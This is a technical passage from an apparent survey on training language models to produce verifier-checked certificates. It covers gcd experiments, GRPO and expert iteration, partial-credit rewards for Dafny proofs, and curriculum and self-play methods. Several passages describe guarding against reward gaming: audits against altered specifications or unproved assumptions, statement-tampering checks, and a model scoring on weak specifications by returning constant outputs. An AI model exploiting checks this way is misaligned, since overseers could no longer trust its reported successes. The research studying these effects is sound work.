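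This update doesn't contain the factor P(t | x) from Transcript Learning because the model already samples each output in proportion to its probability. An unbiased update therefore doesn't help a model that never passes. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and passes with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), so that the gradient of p is p(1 − p). An accepted attempt gives an update of 1 − p and a rejected one gives 0, so the average update is p(1 − p), which equals the gradient. If p is one in a million, the model gets an update of almost 1 once per million attempts on average, and all its other updates are 0.

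Amit and colleagues require a starting model with verifiability clearly above zero, and suggest using Transcript Learning to get one. They do not prove that the reinforcement method converges. The method is a form of policy gradient, a general technique whose convergence is a hard research problem. In the lecture *Self-Proving Models*, Paradise (2026), one of the four researchers, still lists the theory of the method as future work.

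### Results on the greatest common divisor

To test the methods, Amit and colleagues trained a transformer with 6.3 million parameters from scratch on gcd problems alone. They drew numbers up to 10,000 from a distribution that makes small numbers common, and wrote them in base 210. Since 210 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, the last digit in this base shows whether a number is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, just as the last decimal digit shows whether it is divisible by 2 or 5.

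A model trained to output only the gcd was right on 99.8% of pairs. After Transcript Learning, the model gave the right gcd on 98.8% of pairs, but the checker accepted its certificate on only 60.3%. On 38.5% of pairs, it gave the right gcd without a valid certificate. The certificate is probably harder because the gcd is often a small number, while r and s can have four decimal digits and depend on every digit of a and b.

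The results table in the paper lists verifiability of 78.3% after reinforcement learning. The text describes a rise from 40% to 79.3% over four million iterations, but a figure caption puts the starting point at 48%, so the gain is somewhere between 30 and 39 percentage points. Both starting points are below the 60.3% in the results table, so the run presumably started from a less trained model than the one listed there. Reinforcement learning still produced a large improvement, but the evidence is a single run, which took one month and four days on one graphics processor.

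### Adding the steps of Euclid's algorithm

Annotated Transcript Learning did better, with a verifiability of 96.7%. Its transcripts also contain intermediate steps of the calculation that produces r and s. The extended Euclidean algorithm repeatedly divides with remainder and tracks how each remainder is built from a and b. For a = 46 and b = 39, it goes as follows.

| Remainder | Coefficient of 46 | Times the next remainder fits |
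|---|---|---|
| 46 | 1 | 1 |
| 39 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −5 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | −11 | |

Every remainder equals its coefficient times 46 plus some multiple of 39. For example, 4 = −5 × 46 + 6 × 39. Each new coefficient is the coefficient two rows up minus the product of the coefficient one row up and the number in the third column two rows up. The last row gives a gcd of 1 and r = −11. Solving −11 × 46 + 39s = 1 gives s = 13.

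The annotated transcript consists of the gcd, the first T rows of the table, and then r and s. A simple program removes the rows before the output reaches the checker, so a mistake in a row doesn't affect the reward unless it leads to a wrong r or s. Because the gcd comes first, the rows can help the model find the certificate but not the answer.

Amit and colleagues tested whether the models had only learned to carry out the algorithm row by row. Such a model could certify a pair only if the algorithm finished within the T steps that the model writes down. With T = 3, for example, it would fail on 46 and 39, which take five steps. To estimate this limit, they sampled 100,000 pairs and counted how many the algorithm finished within T steps. They then trained three models for each of several values of T. Verifiability rose with T and exceeded the row-by-row limit at every value, so the models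 must have certified some pairs that needed more steps than they wrote. The test doesn't show how. The models may have carried out several steps at once internally, or relied on patterns among the small numbers that were common in training.

The choice of base had a smaller effect. Amit and colleagues trained models with plain transcripts in 68 bases, and verifiability was a few percentage points higher in bases with more distinct prime factors.

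The annotation experiments took about 75 minutes per run, compared with more than a month for reinforcement learning. Annotation is clearly the better choice for the gcd, but it requires an algorithm whose steps can serve as examples. Reinforcement learning needs only the checker, so it can still be used when no such algorithm exists.

A warm start can also teach the model unwanted patterns that the examples share. For example, Zouak and colleagues' model stopped recognising true theorems after supervised training on counterexamples.

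### Certificates from existing algorithms

The simplest source of certificates for a warm start is a certifying algorithm. For example, the extended Euclidean algorithm can quickly produce the coefficients r and s that certify the greatest common divisor for millions of pairs of integers. This approach is more useful when the algorithm is slow or works only on small problems, because the model may learn to solve problems that the algorithm can't solve in practice. There is little need for a trained model when a fast algorithm already handles every problem.

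A Lyapunov function, for example, certifies that a dynamical system is stable. A dynamical system is a set of equations for how some quantities change over time, and it is stable at a resting point if it stays close to that point whenever it starts close enough. Like an energy, a Lyapunov function is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, grows without limit far away, and never increases as the system moves. Nobody knows a general method for finding one. When the equations are polynomials, existing programs can search for one that is a sum of squares, but they become very slow as the system grows.

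Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, used such a program to make training data. They generated random polynomial systems, ran the program on them, and kept those it solved. These examples had at most three equations. On random systems with two to five equations, the program took 935 seconds per system on average. Their trained models took about 14 seconds to propose and check 50 candidates.

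### Building the problem from the certificate

When no suitable algorithm exists, a program can often choose a certificate first and build a problem that it fits. To make a factoring problem, for example, it can choose some prime numbers and multiply them. To make a graph with a valid three-colouring, it can colour the vertices at random and then add edges only between vertices of different colours. This method is fast and always produces a valid certificate, but the training problems can be unrepresentative or too easy.

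A problem can give away its certificate. If the program that generates the problem numbers all the red vertices first, then the green ones, then the blue ones, a model can work out the colours from the numbers without using the edges. Shuffling the numbers fixes this leak.

The program can also generate some problems too often. Suppose it always uses equally many vertices of each colour and a fixed number of edges. A graph with a thousand such colourings can then arise in a thousand ways, so it appears a thousand times as often as a graph with only one. Graphs with few colourings will be rare in the training set, and these are often the hard ones.

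Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, measured a similar bias in integration problems, where a checker can test a solution by differentiating it. Differentiating is much easier than integrating, so they used what they call backward generation: they generated random functions, differentiated them, and used the derivatives as problems and the original functions as solutions. For comparison, they also used forward generation, which draws random problems and keeps those that existing software can solve.

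The backward problems averaged 70 tokens and their solutions 21, while the forward problems averaged 19 tokens and their solutions 50. A program that generates random functions is very unlikely to produce the long solution to a short problem such as x³ sin x. Models trained on one kind of problem did badly on the other. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) cites Lample and Charton's result that a model trained only on forward problems solved 17.2% of backward ones, and notes that the reverse test gave similar results.

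Alfarano and colleagues also used backward generation, and had to keep it from making the problems easier. If they had built each stable system by simply letting it move in the direction in which a chosen Lyapunov function falls fastest, the model could have recovered the function by integrating the equations, which is much easier than finding a Lyapunov function in general. They therefore multiplied the terms by random non-negative functions and added random motion at right angles to that direction. This added motion does not change the Lyapunov function's value.

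For instance, take two quantities u and v, and the function F = u² + v². Moving along the steepest fall gives the system du/dt = −2u, dv/dt = −2v. Adding the sideways motion (−3uv, 3u²) gives

du/dt = −2u − 3uv, dv/dt = −2v + 3u².

The rate of change of F is 2u(−2u − 3uv) + 2v(−2v + 3u²) = −4u² − 4v², which is never positive, so F is still a valid certificate. F is now harder to find because integrating the two equations separately no longer works.

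A model trained on a million backward-generated polynomial systems solved nearly all new systems of the same kind. Given 50 guesses per system, it also solved 73% of a set of forward-generated systems. This suggests that it had learned more than how to reverse the generator, since a model that had learned only that would score close to zero on this set. It scored only 35% on a second forward-generated set, but the certificates required there were of a weaker kind that need not be positive everywhere, so the task was slightly different as well as the problems. Adding 300 examples from the second set's source to the training data raised the score on that set from 35% to 89%, and on the first set from 73% to 83%. If a slow algorithm can solve even a few hundred typical problems, running it for the warm start is well worthwhile.

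### A limit on fast generators

In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) proved that part of the bias is unavoidable when a generator must produce both yes and no problems with correct labels. Their theorem covers NP-hard problems, including three-colouring, and assumes, as most computer scientists believe, that some of these problems have no short certificates for a no answer. Under this assumption, every fast generator leaves out part of the problem space, and the problems it produces form an easier task.

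A generator's random choices are a certificate, because anyone can rerun the generator with the same choices and confirm that it produces the same problem and label. So every problem with the label "no" that a fast generator can produce has a short certificate. If some "no" problems have no short certificate, a fast generator can never produce them.

In an experiment on database queries, Yehuda and colleagues labelled a small set of problems with an exact solver, then made many variants of each through rewrites that preserve the label. Their model was right on 94.2% of new problems made the same way. Its accuracy was lower on the full set of small problems, where always answering "no" would have scored above 90%, and lower still on a balanced set of large ones. A model's score on problems from the generator that made its training data can therefore greatly overstate its accuracy on other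 problems.

The theorem is less of an obstacle for yes answers. A generator that chooses the colouring first can produce any three-colourable graph, provided it allows every colouring and every set of permitted edges. It still produces these graphs with the wrong frequencies, but reinforcement learning can help correct for this. Once the model's certificates sometimes pass the checker, training no longer needs problems that come with certificates, so it can use problems from the target distribution.

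Alfarano and colleagues tried a simple version of this. They ran their trained model on random polynomial systems, collected the solutions that the checker accepted, and continued supervised training on them. After training on 1,000 of these solutions, the model solved 13.5% of new random systems of two or three equations, up from 11.7%, and 11.9% of systems of two to five equations, up from 9.6%. Its scores on the two forward-generated test sets hardly changed. With 5,000 solutions, the gains on random systems were no larger, and the scores on the forward-generated test sets fell from 93% to 85% and from 84% to 72%.

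## Learning from an accept-or-reject signal

After a warm start, the checker accepts some of the model's outputs, and reinforcement learning can make such outputs more common. A binary reward, which is either 1 or 0, carries little information per attempt, because a rejected certificate gets 0 whether it was nearly right or nonsense. The reinforcement method of Amit and colleagues ignores rejected attempts. GRPO, which most of the work below uses, learns from both accepted and rejected attempts by comparing several attempts at the same problem.

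### Scoring attempts against each other

If attempt i out of n earns the reward rᵢ, its score, which researchers call the advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the n rewards) / (standard deviation of the n rewards).

Suppose the checker accepts one attempt out of 16. The mean reward is 1/16 = 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375) ≈ 0.242. The accepted attempt scores (1 − 0.0625)/0.242 ≈ +3.87, and each rejected attempt scores −0.0625/0.242 ≈ −0.26. In general, if the checker accepts k attempts out of n, each accepted attempt scores √((n − k)/k) and each rejected one scores −√(k/(n − k)).

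| Accepted out of 16 | Score of each accepted attempt | Score of each rejected attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none rejected |

The only success on a hard problem therefore scores 15 times as much as each of the 15 successes on an easy problem. The update raises or lowers the probability of each attempt in proportion to its score. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so GRPO also reinforces any faulty reasoning that came before a valid certificate.

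Two limits keep the updates small. An accepted attempt stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by a set proportion, often 20%. Many training programs also add a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

### When every attempt gets the same reward

If the checker accepts all 16 attempts or rejects all 16, every score is zero, so the problem affects the model only through the penalty. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this "advantage collapse."

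On hard problems, the checker often rejects every attempt. The chance of at least one acceptance in 16 attempts is about 15% at a pass rate of 1%, and about 1.6% at a pass rate of 0.1%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* also accounts for groups where every attempt passes, and gives the chance that a group contains both outcomes as 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the pass rate and n is the number of attempts. For 16 attempts, this is above 99.9% at a pass rate of 50% and 81% at 10%, but only 15% at 99%. A large training set can therefore contain few problems the model can learn from, so selecting problems by pass rate matters.

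One remedy is to make more attempts at each problem, but this takes a lot of compute. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a model needs 693 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. While that chance is still small, making four times as many attempts roughly quadruples it. Trying four times as many problems of the same difficulty would yield just as many successes, so extra attempts at the same problem are mainly useful when there are few problems to choose from.

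Generating and checking attempts can also take up most of the training time. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) trained a model to write Lean proofs, with 32 attempts at each of 16 theorems per batch. Generating and checking these 512 attempts took about 120 seconds, and updating the model took about 70.

Another remedy is to discard groups with identical rewards and keep sampling until there are enough mixed groups for a full update. He and colleagues did this with a buffer of recent attempts. Discarding uninformative groups keeps them from diluting the update, but the computing time used to sample them is still wasted. At a pass rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 are discarded. This method also doesn't help with problems the model never solves.

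### Expert iteration

A simpler method is expert iteration, which uses supervised training on the model's accepted outputs, has the improved model make new attempts, and repeats the cycle. According to He and colleagues, it was first used for theorem proving in 2022 and then became the dominant way to train theorem provers. The supervised training on accepted Lyapunov functions described earlier was a single round of expert iteration.

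Expert iteration doesn't compare attempts, so it can learn from a single success. That success can come from any source, such as a slow search or an older version of the model, and the training program can reuse it in every later round. The main disadvantage is that the model learns nothing from rejected attempts. Easy problems can also dominate the training data. In 100 attempts each, a problem with a 90% pass rate yields about 90 certificates and one with a 1% pass rate yields about one, so it is sensible to limit the number kept per problem.

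Repeated rounds of training can make a model's proofs less varied. He et al. cite earlier work that reduced this loss by averaging the trained model's parameters with those of an earlier version. They also report that their variant of GRPO did substantially better than expert iteration.

### Common proofs and rare proofs

They designed that variant to address a weakness they found in ordinary GRPO. Their starting model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which already had supervised training on Lean proofs. They trained it on 9,600 theorems, most of which an earlier, very compute-intensive search had shown to be provable, and tested it on 200 others. They measured pass@N, the share of theorems for which Lean accepts at least one of N proofs.

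GRPO greatly improved the results when the model had up to 16 attempts. The advantage shrank with more attempts, and with several hundred the trained model did worse than the starting model. This matters because Lean can check hundreds of proofs and a user needs only one that passes.

To explain the result, He and colleagues consider a theorem with pass rate p, for which pass@N is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ on average. Suppose training multiplies p by 1.2. If p was 1/2, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, but pass@512 was already almost 100% and can barely improve. If p was 1/512, pass@1 hardly changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. Improving pass@N for large N therefore requires making rare proofs more common.

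GRPO mostly failed to do this. For the first 800 training theorems, He and colleagues ranked the 32 proofs of each theorem by their probability under the starting model, then checked which accepted proofs had become more probable by the end of training. Proofs that were already probable were much more likely to have become more so, and the least probable almost never had. The GRPO formula itself doesn't favour common proofs, since all accepted attempts in a group get the same score. They suspect the bias comes from the optimiser, the procedure that turns scores into parameter changes. They found the same pattern in a toy problem with 128 possible actions and a very small network.

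Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, gives common proofs a smaller reward. Among the proofs in a group that Lean accepts, the reward rises steadily from 0.75 for the group's most probable proof to about 1 for its least probable. Rejected proofs still get 0. If Lean accepts only the most and least probable of 32 proofs, both score +3.87 under ordinary GRPO. With the new reward, the common one scores +3.27 and the rare one +4.40.

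As a side effect, this can make correct proofs of easy theorems less probable. If Lean accepts 31 of the 32 proofs, the average reward is about 0.84, so a very common correct proof with a reward of 0.75 gets a negative score. That may be why He and colleagues saw slightly worse results with one or two attempts.

Making several passes over each batch also helped. Common proofs quickly reach the limit on how much their probability can rise, so later passes mainly affect the rare ones. Each extra pass added about 70 seconds per batch, and training became unstable with four passes.

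With 32 attempts per theorem, the untrained model proved 7,707 of the 9,600 training theorems. A model trained with ordinary GRPO proved 7,860 during training, and one trained with the unlikeliness reward and two passes per batch proved 8,065. Each theorem appeared only once, so these gains must come from learning on other theorems. The improved versions also had a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. That penalty alone stopped the decline at high N but did not substantially improve performance.

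In a larger run on 11,000 theorems, the improved method raised pass@128 on the 200 test theorems from 83.1% to 88.8%. On miniF2F, a standard set of 244 competition-style problems, pass@128 rose only from 49.2% to 50.6%. DeepSeek's own version of the model, trained with GRPO, scored 87.5% on the test theorems and 51.2% on miniF2F. So ordinary GRPO can also improve results when the model gets many attempts, and the decline that He and colleagues first saw probably depends on the details of training.

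### Letting the model read the checker's messages

Many checkers can report why they rejected a certificate. A gcd checker, for example, could report that ra + sb came to 36 when the claimed gcd was 18. If the model reads this and tries again within the same episode, more episodes may end in success. However, the messages help only if the model can use them, since twenty tries that ignore them are no better than twenty separate attempts.

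Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models this way to write programs with proofs. Most of their tasks are in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each task has a specification stating what the program must guarantee. For example, the specification might require a program that searches a list for x to return the position of the first x, or the length of the list if x is absent.

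The verifier usually needs hints, called annotations, to prove that a program meets its specification. The most important are loop invariants, which are facts that hold before a loop starts and after each iteration. In the search program, one invariant is that no entry before position i equals x. The verifier breaks the proof into small logical claims, called obligations, and passes them to an automatic solver. In certificate terms, the specification is the statement, the program is the answer and the annotations are the certificate.

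Ma and colleagues set two kinds of task. In code generation, the model writes both the program and the annotations. In annotation repair, it gets a correct program and writes only the annotations. The model has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read which obligations failed, run the program, and submit answers, the best of which counts.

An audit also checks every submission. It confirms that the specification is unchanged and that the annotations don't tell the verifier to assume something without proof. The score of a submission is

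s = Ω + 2V − C − 3U.

V is 1 if the verifier accepts the submission and the audit finds no problem, C is 1 if the specification has changed, and U is 1 if the submission contains an unproved assumption. Otherwise each is 0. Ω is the weighted share of obligations that the verifier proved, so the reward gives partial credit.

To compute Ω, the training environment sorts obligations into five categories: what the program guarantees when it finishes, what must hold when one part calls another, safety, loop invariants and termination. It counts the obligations in each category before the model starts, so the model can't raise its score by adding trivial ones. Suppose a code generation task has three guarantees and two safety conditions, and the two categories have weights 1 and 0.5. If the verifier proves everything except one guarantee, then Ω = (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5 ≈ 0.78. For annotation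 repair, the environment also tests whether the model's annotations imply intermediate facts from a hidden reference proof.

An incomplete proof scores between 0 and 1, and a complete one scores at least 2. But changing the specification lowers the score to 0 or below, and an unproved assumption lowers it to −2 or below. An episode with no submission scores −1.5, because without this penalty the share of such episodes rose early in training.

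Ma and colleagues trained the models with GRPO, using eight episodes per task for the largest model (35 billion parameters) and four for the others. When the largest model was trained on Dafny code generation, a second model rewrote the annotations in each submission, and the better version counted. They had trained this second model on annotation repair and then left it unchanged.

They compared this reward with a binary one under otherwise identical settings, and with supervised training on reference proofs. The table shows the share of held-out Dafny tasks that the 35-billion-parameter model solved.

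| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Supervised, on reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Binary reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Reward with partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

For each run, Ma and colleagues report the version of the model that did best on the held-out tasks, so all the trained scores are probably a little too high. The two rewards differ by about two tasks out of 129 on annotation repair and about 28 out of 124 on code generation. The code generation difference is too large to be explained by picking the best version. The second model doesn't explain it either, since the run with partial credit reached 88.7% without it, and the binary run had a second model of its own.

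Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to groups in which every episode fails, where a binary reward gives no signal but partial credit still ranks the attempts. This probably explains part of it, but the untrained model solved about two thirds of each kind of task, so average difficulty can't explain why the gap is so much larger for code generation.

They also used SWE-Proof, a set of Python verification tasks based on real software changes. There, the 35-billion-parameter model improved from 56.3% to 100% on code generation and from 3.1% to 68.8% on annotation repair. Models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters never exceeded 3.4% on annotation repair, and all ended training at 0%. Partial credit was evidently not enough to train models this weak at the task.

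The model became better at recovering from failure during training. When its first submission failed on SWE-Proof annotation repair, it eventually succeeded in 9% of episodes early in training and 49% late in training. On Dafny code generation, this recovery rate rose from 38% to 54%.

This training takes a lot of compute. Each step of a Dafny run took about an hour on 32 GPUs, and the runs had 110 to 185 steps. Updating the model took just over half of that time and generating text took about a third, so the verifier was not the bottleneck.

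### A smaller study with less success at repair

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, describes smaller experiments with Dafny. The first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 tasks. The reward was 1 for a verified program and 0.1 for one that compiled but failed verification. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.02 to 0.58, but much of the success came from weak specifications. One required only a non-negative result, so a program that always returned 0 passed.

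The thesis then describes a stricter set of 919 training tasks, selected with a language model's help. The average held-out reward reached only 0.25 and fell to 0.10 by the end. Better specifications made the reward more meaningful but successes rarer, so the model had less to learn from.

The next experiment used a model with 30 billion parameters and allowed up to four tries. After each failure, the model received its latest program and the verifier's messages. The reward was 1 for success on the first try, and each further try reduced it by a quarter. The share of held-out tasks solved within four tries rose from 5.4% to 31.1%.

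Very little of this came from repair after a failed try. The model had mainly learned to write better programs on its first try. Of 90 successful episodes in the validation logs, 87 succeeded on the first try. In the training logs, in more than half of the episodes that began with a failure, the model's later edits shrank to nothing or almost nothing.

Ma and colleagues may have seen more recovery for several reasons: their model was larger, had more turns, kept the whole conversation in view and received more detailed partial credit. Nobody has tested these differences separately.

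The thesis also covers Lean, but without training. A fixed model solved 46.2% of a small set of tasks when it revised its proofs after reading error messages, and 69.2% when a surrounding program also split the tasks into smaller goals. A model can therefore get some of the benefit of checker messages without reinforcement learning.

### New abilities or greater reliability

A language model gives every possible output some probability, so it could in principle produce any certificate. In practice, most of the recent evidence suggests that training with binary rewards mainly makes existing abilities more reliable and seldom lets a model solve problems that it would have failed before training even with hundreds of attempts.

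Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning on physics and mathematics problems. When the earlier version often ran out of space before answering, most of the change came from whether the model finished; otherwise, the gain came mainly from being right more often. Yang counted a problem as newly solved if the earlier version had finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong, and subtracted problems where the reverse was true. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to accuracy on any of the four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% still looked like real gains after more sampling or a closer reading.

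Smaller studies have similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training. Before training, the model still solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had an untrained model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. Training improved a few important decisions but also made the model's attempts less varied.

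A more reliable model is still useful when a checker is available. If training raises the pass rate from 1% to 20%, the average number of attempts needed for a valid certificate falls from 100 to 5.

Models may need outside help to gain new abilities. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five models on competition mathematics with 256 attempts per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved by 0.5 percentage points on average. Three rounds of a different procedure raised the share by 9.8 points over the untrained models. Each round began with supervised training on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of the weaker model's ability, followed by GRPO. The stronger model's solutions probably supplied much of the new ability, although the procedure also changed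 which problems the models trained on.

Some evidence supports the other side. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites ProRL, a project in which long training enabled a model to solve new problems on some difficult tasks, while progress stalled on others.

Most of these studies compare final answers with an answer key, which can make untrained models look better than they are. Answers in the competition that Zhang and colleagues used are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some of a model's 256 attempts may be right by luck. Lean proofs don't have this problem, which makes the results of He and colleagues especially useful. In their experiments, one GRPO run fell behind the starting model at several hundred attempts, but two other trained models beat the starting model at 128.

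He et al. found that DeepSeek's model proved 47.1% of the 244 miniF2F problems within 32 attempts after supervised training, and 49.2% after reinforcement learning. Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, argues that reinforcement learning created the model's proving ability because the original version proved none of these problems, but this comparison skips the supervised stage. Burton's figure for the final model is only 17%, so something in Burton's setup probably prevented many valid proofs from passing.

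In work on certificates, the rise from 3.1% to 68.8% on SWE-Proof is the most promising sign that training can give a model a new ability. But Ma and colleagues ran only one test episode per task, so it is unclear how many of these tasks the untrained model could have solved in several hundred episodes.

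## Choosing problems of the right difficulty

With GRPO and a binary reward, a model learns only from problems that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails, because the method compares rewards within a group of attempts and gets no signal when they are all the same. The set of such problems changes as the model improves. A training program can order problems by features known in advance, measure the model's pass rate on each one, or create new problems during training.

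### Difficulty set in advance

A program that generates problems can control the features that usually make them harder. For the gcd, these are the size of the two numbers and the number of divisions in Euclid's algorithm. For satisfiability, they are the number of variables and the ratio of clauses to variables. A clause is a condition such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and every clause in the formula must hold. For certifying that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, the feature is the polynomial's degree. For theorems, the usual measure is the length of the shortest known proof.

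A model is likely to succeed first on small problems, where even random guessing earns some reward. A random setting of the variables satisfies a clause on three different variables with probability 7/8. For a formula with 5 variables and 21 random clauses, it satisfies every clause with probability (7/8)²¹, or about 6%. With 50 variables and 210 clauses, the same ratio of clauses to variables, the probability is less than one in a trillion.

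Size is an unreliable guide to the difficulty of a gcd problem. Euclid's algorithm needs only two divisions for 1,000,000 and 999,999, and r = 1, s = −1 certifies that their gcd is 1. For 987 and 610 it needs 14 divisions, and the smallest certificate is r = 233, s = −377. Size only gives an upper limit, because the number of divisions is never more than five times the number of decimal digits in the smaller number. Sorting gcd problems by the number of divisions is therefore better, and a program can count the divisions with very little computation.

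In satisfiability, the ratio of clauses to variables can affect difficulty more than the number of variables does. Random formulas with three variables per clause change from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable at a ratio of about 4.27, and formulas near that ratio are the hardest for standard solvers. A formula with 300 variables at a ratio of 4.3 is usually much harder than one with 1,000 variables at a ratio of 2. Raising the ratio past 4.27 also changes the certificates from mostly satisfying assignments to mostly refutations.

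A polynomial's degree can also be a poor guide to difficulty. The polynomial x¹⁰⁰ + 1 has degree 100, but it is obviously the sum of the squares of x⁵⁰ and 1. The polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 has degree only 6 and is never negative, but it has no certificate of this form because it is not a sum of squares of polynomials.

A problem with a short certificate can still be hard. The two prime factors of a 600-digit number fit in a few lines, but if both primes are large and well chosen, no known method finds them in a reasonable time on existing computers. A two-colouring of a chain of 10,000 vertices is much longer but easy to find, because the colours just alternate. Size measures how much the model has to read and write, while difficulty depends on how hard the right output is to find and on what the model has already learned.

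### Measuring difficulty on the model

A more direct method is to let the model attempt each problem several times and record its pass rate, p. The best value to aim for depends on the variance of the reward. Because the reward R is 0 or 1, R² equals R, so both have mean p. The variance is therefore

p − p² = p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)².

This is largest when p is 1/2 and zero when p is 0 or 1.

The variance matters because it limits the gradient. For a single problem x, the derivation for Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback gives ∇p = E[R ∇log P(t | x)], averaged over the model's outputs t. The average of ∇log P is zero, since probabilities always add up to 1, so subtracting p from the reward changes nothing:

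∇p = E[(R − p) ∇log P(t | x)].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product, then gives

|∇p| ≤ √(p(1 − p)) × √(E|∇log P(t | x)|²).

The first factor on the right shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. In the earlier one-parameter model, the second factor is also √(p(1 − p)) and the two sides are equal, so the gradient is exactly p(1 − p).

| Pass rate | p(1 − p) | Share of the maximum |
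|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 25% or 75% | 0.1875 | 75% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 36% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | 4% |

The peak at a 50% pass rate is broad, so hitting it exactly gains little. GRPO flattens the peak further by dividing by the standard deviation, which enlarges the scores in groups with small variance. Avoiding pass rates near 0 and 1 matters much more, because the attempts in most groups there all pass or all fail.

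The formula gives the same value to pass rates of 10% and 90%, but there are good reasons to prefer the harder problem. The model has more to gain on it, and its pass rate will move through the most informative range as it rises, while the easier problem is about to leave that range. High variance also doesn't guarantee that the model can learn anything. If a checker accepted outputs at random half the time, the variance would be at its maximum and the model would learn nothing.

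Pass rates estimated from a few attempts are noisy. In eight attempts, a model has a 43% chance of passing every time on a problem with a true pass rate of 90%, and a 66% chance of failing every time on one with a true pass rate of 5%. Permanently dropping every problem with a measured rate of 0% or 100% would lose many useful ones.

### The selection rule for LongCat-Flash-Prover

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026), which describes a Lean model with 560 billion parameters, gives a rule that allows for this noise. In each of several training rounds, the current model attempted every problem N times, and the team calculated the share of attempts that passed both Lean and a separate check for tampering with the statement. They call this share "difficulty", although a higher value means an easier problem.

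- If the pass rate is 0, the problem stays in the pool for later rounds.
- If the pass rate is 1 in two or more consecutive rounds, the problem leaves the pool.
- For tasks in which the model uses tools such as the Lean compiler, only problems with a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1 go into the training sets, both for supervised training and for reinforcement learning.

Waiting for a second perfect round makes a useful problem less likely to leave the pool by chance. If N were eight, a problem with a steady 90% pass rate would have a perfect score in 43% of single rounds, but both rounds would be perfect in only 19% of pairs.

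The team also changed how the model worked on problems it couldn't solve. The model first wrote N whole proofs. If they all failed, it took the one with the fewest errors and revised it using Lean's messages. If that failed too, it wrote a sketch, which proves the theorem from several smaller unproved lemmas, and then tried to prove each lemma. This can turn a problem with a pass rate of 0 into several problems with higher pass rates, provided the lemmas are true and easier to prove.

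### Conjectures at the edge of the model's ability

A model training on a fixed set of problems eventually runs out of useful ones. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) measured how much this can slow training, using a model that wrote proofs in Isabelle, another proof assistant. After the model had proved 11.4% of the statements in a large training set, they had it make 2.5 million attempts at the remaining 79,000. Only 131 attempts succeeded, about one in 19,000. Expert iteration trains on successful attempts, so it had almost no new proofs to train on.

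Self-play Theorem Proving has the model invent new statements as well as prove them. As conjecturer, the model receives a theorem, a proof of it and a lemma used in the proof, and writes a related conjecture. As prover, it makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and each unproved statement in the training set. For example, given the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, the model conjectured that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. The conjecture is harder to prove than the theorem, but similar methods work.

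The conjecturer then trains on its own best conjectures, which Dong and Ma select in four steps:

1. Keep conjectures with a pass rate above 0 and at most 1/4, which means between one and eight accepted proofs out of 32.
2. Require that an accepted proof use the lemma given to the conjecturer, so that the conjecture stays related to the original theorem.
3. Drop the 20% of the remaining conjectures whose shortest proof is shortest relative to the length of the conjecture. These tend to be complicated statements with simple proofs.
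4. Give more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved statements, so that the model doesn't concentrate on a single topic.

The prover trains on accepted proofs of statements with pass rates below 1/2. The conjecturer cannot earn credit for a false conjecture, because the first step requires at least one accepted proof. It can still earn credit for a pointless conjecture, such as one with contradictory assumptions, which is provable whatever its conclusion.

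At the same point in the Isabelle run, the prover proved at least 47% of the generated conjectures. In the main experiment, which used Lean, the model wrote 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs over 48 rounds. It proved 28.5% of the roughly 89,000 statements in the training set, compared with about 13% for the best earlier result, which used expert iteration. That result came from a different model, but self-play also beat expert iteration in Dong and Ma's own runs when both methods had the same number of attempts.

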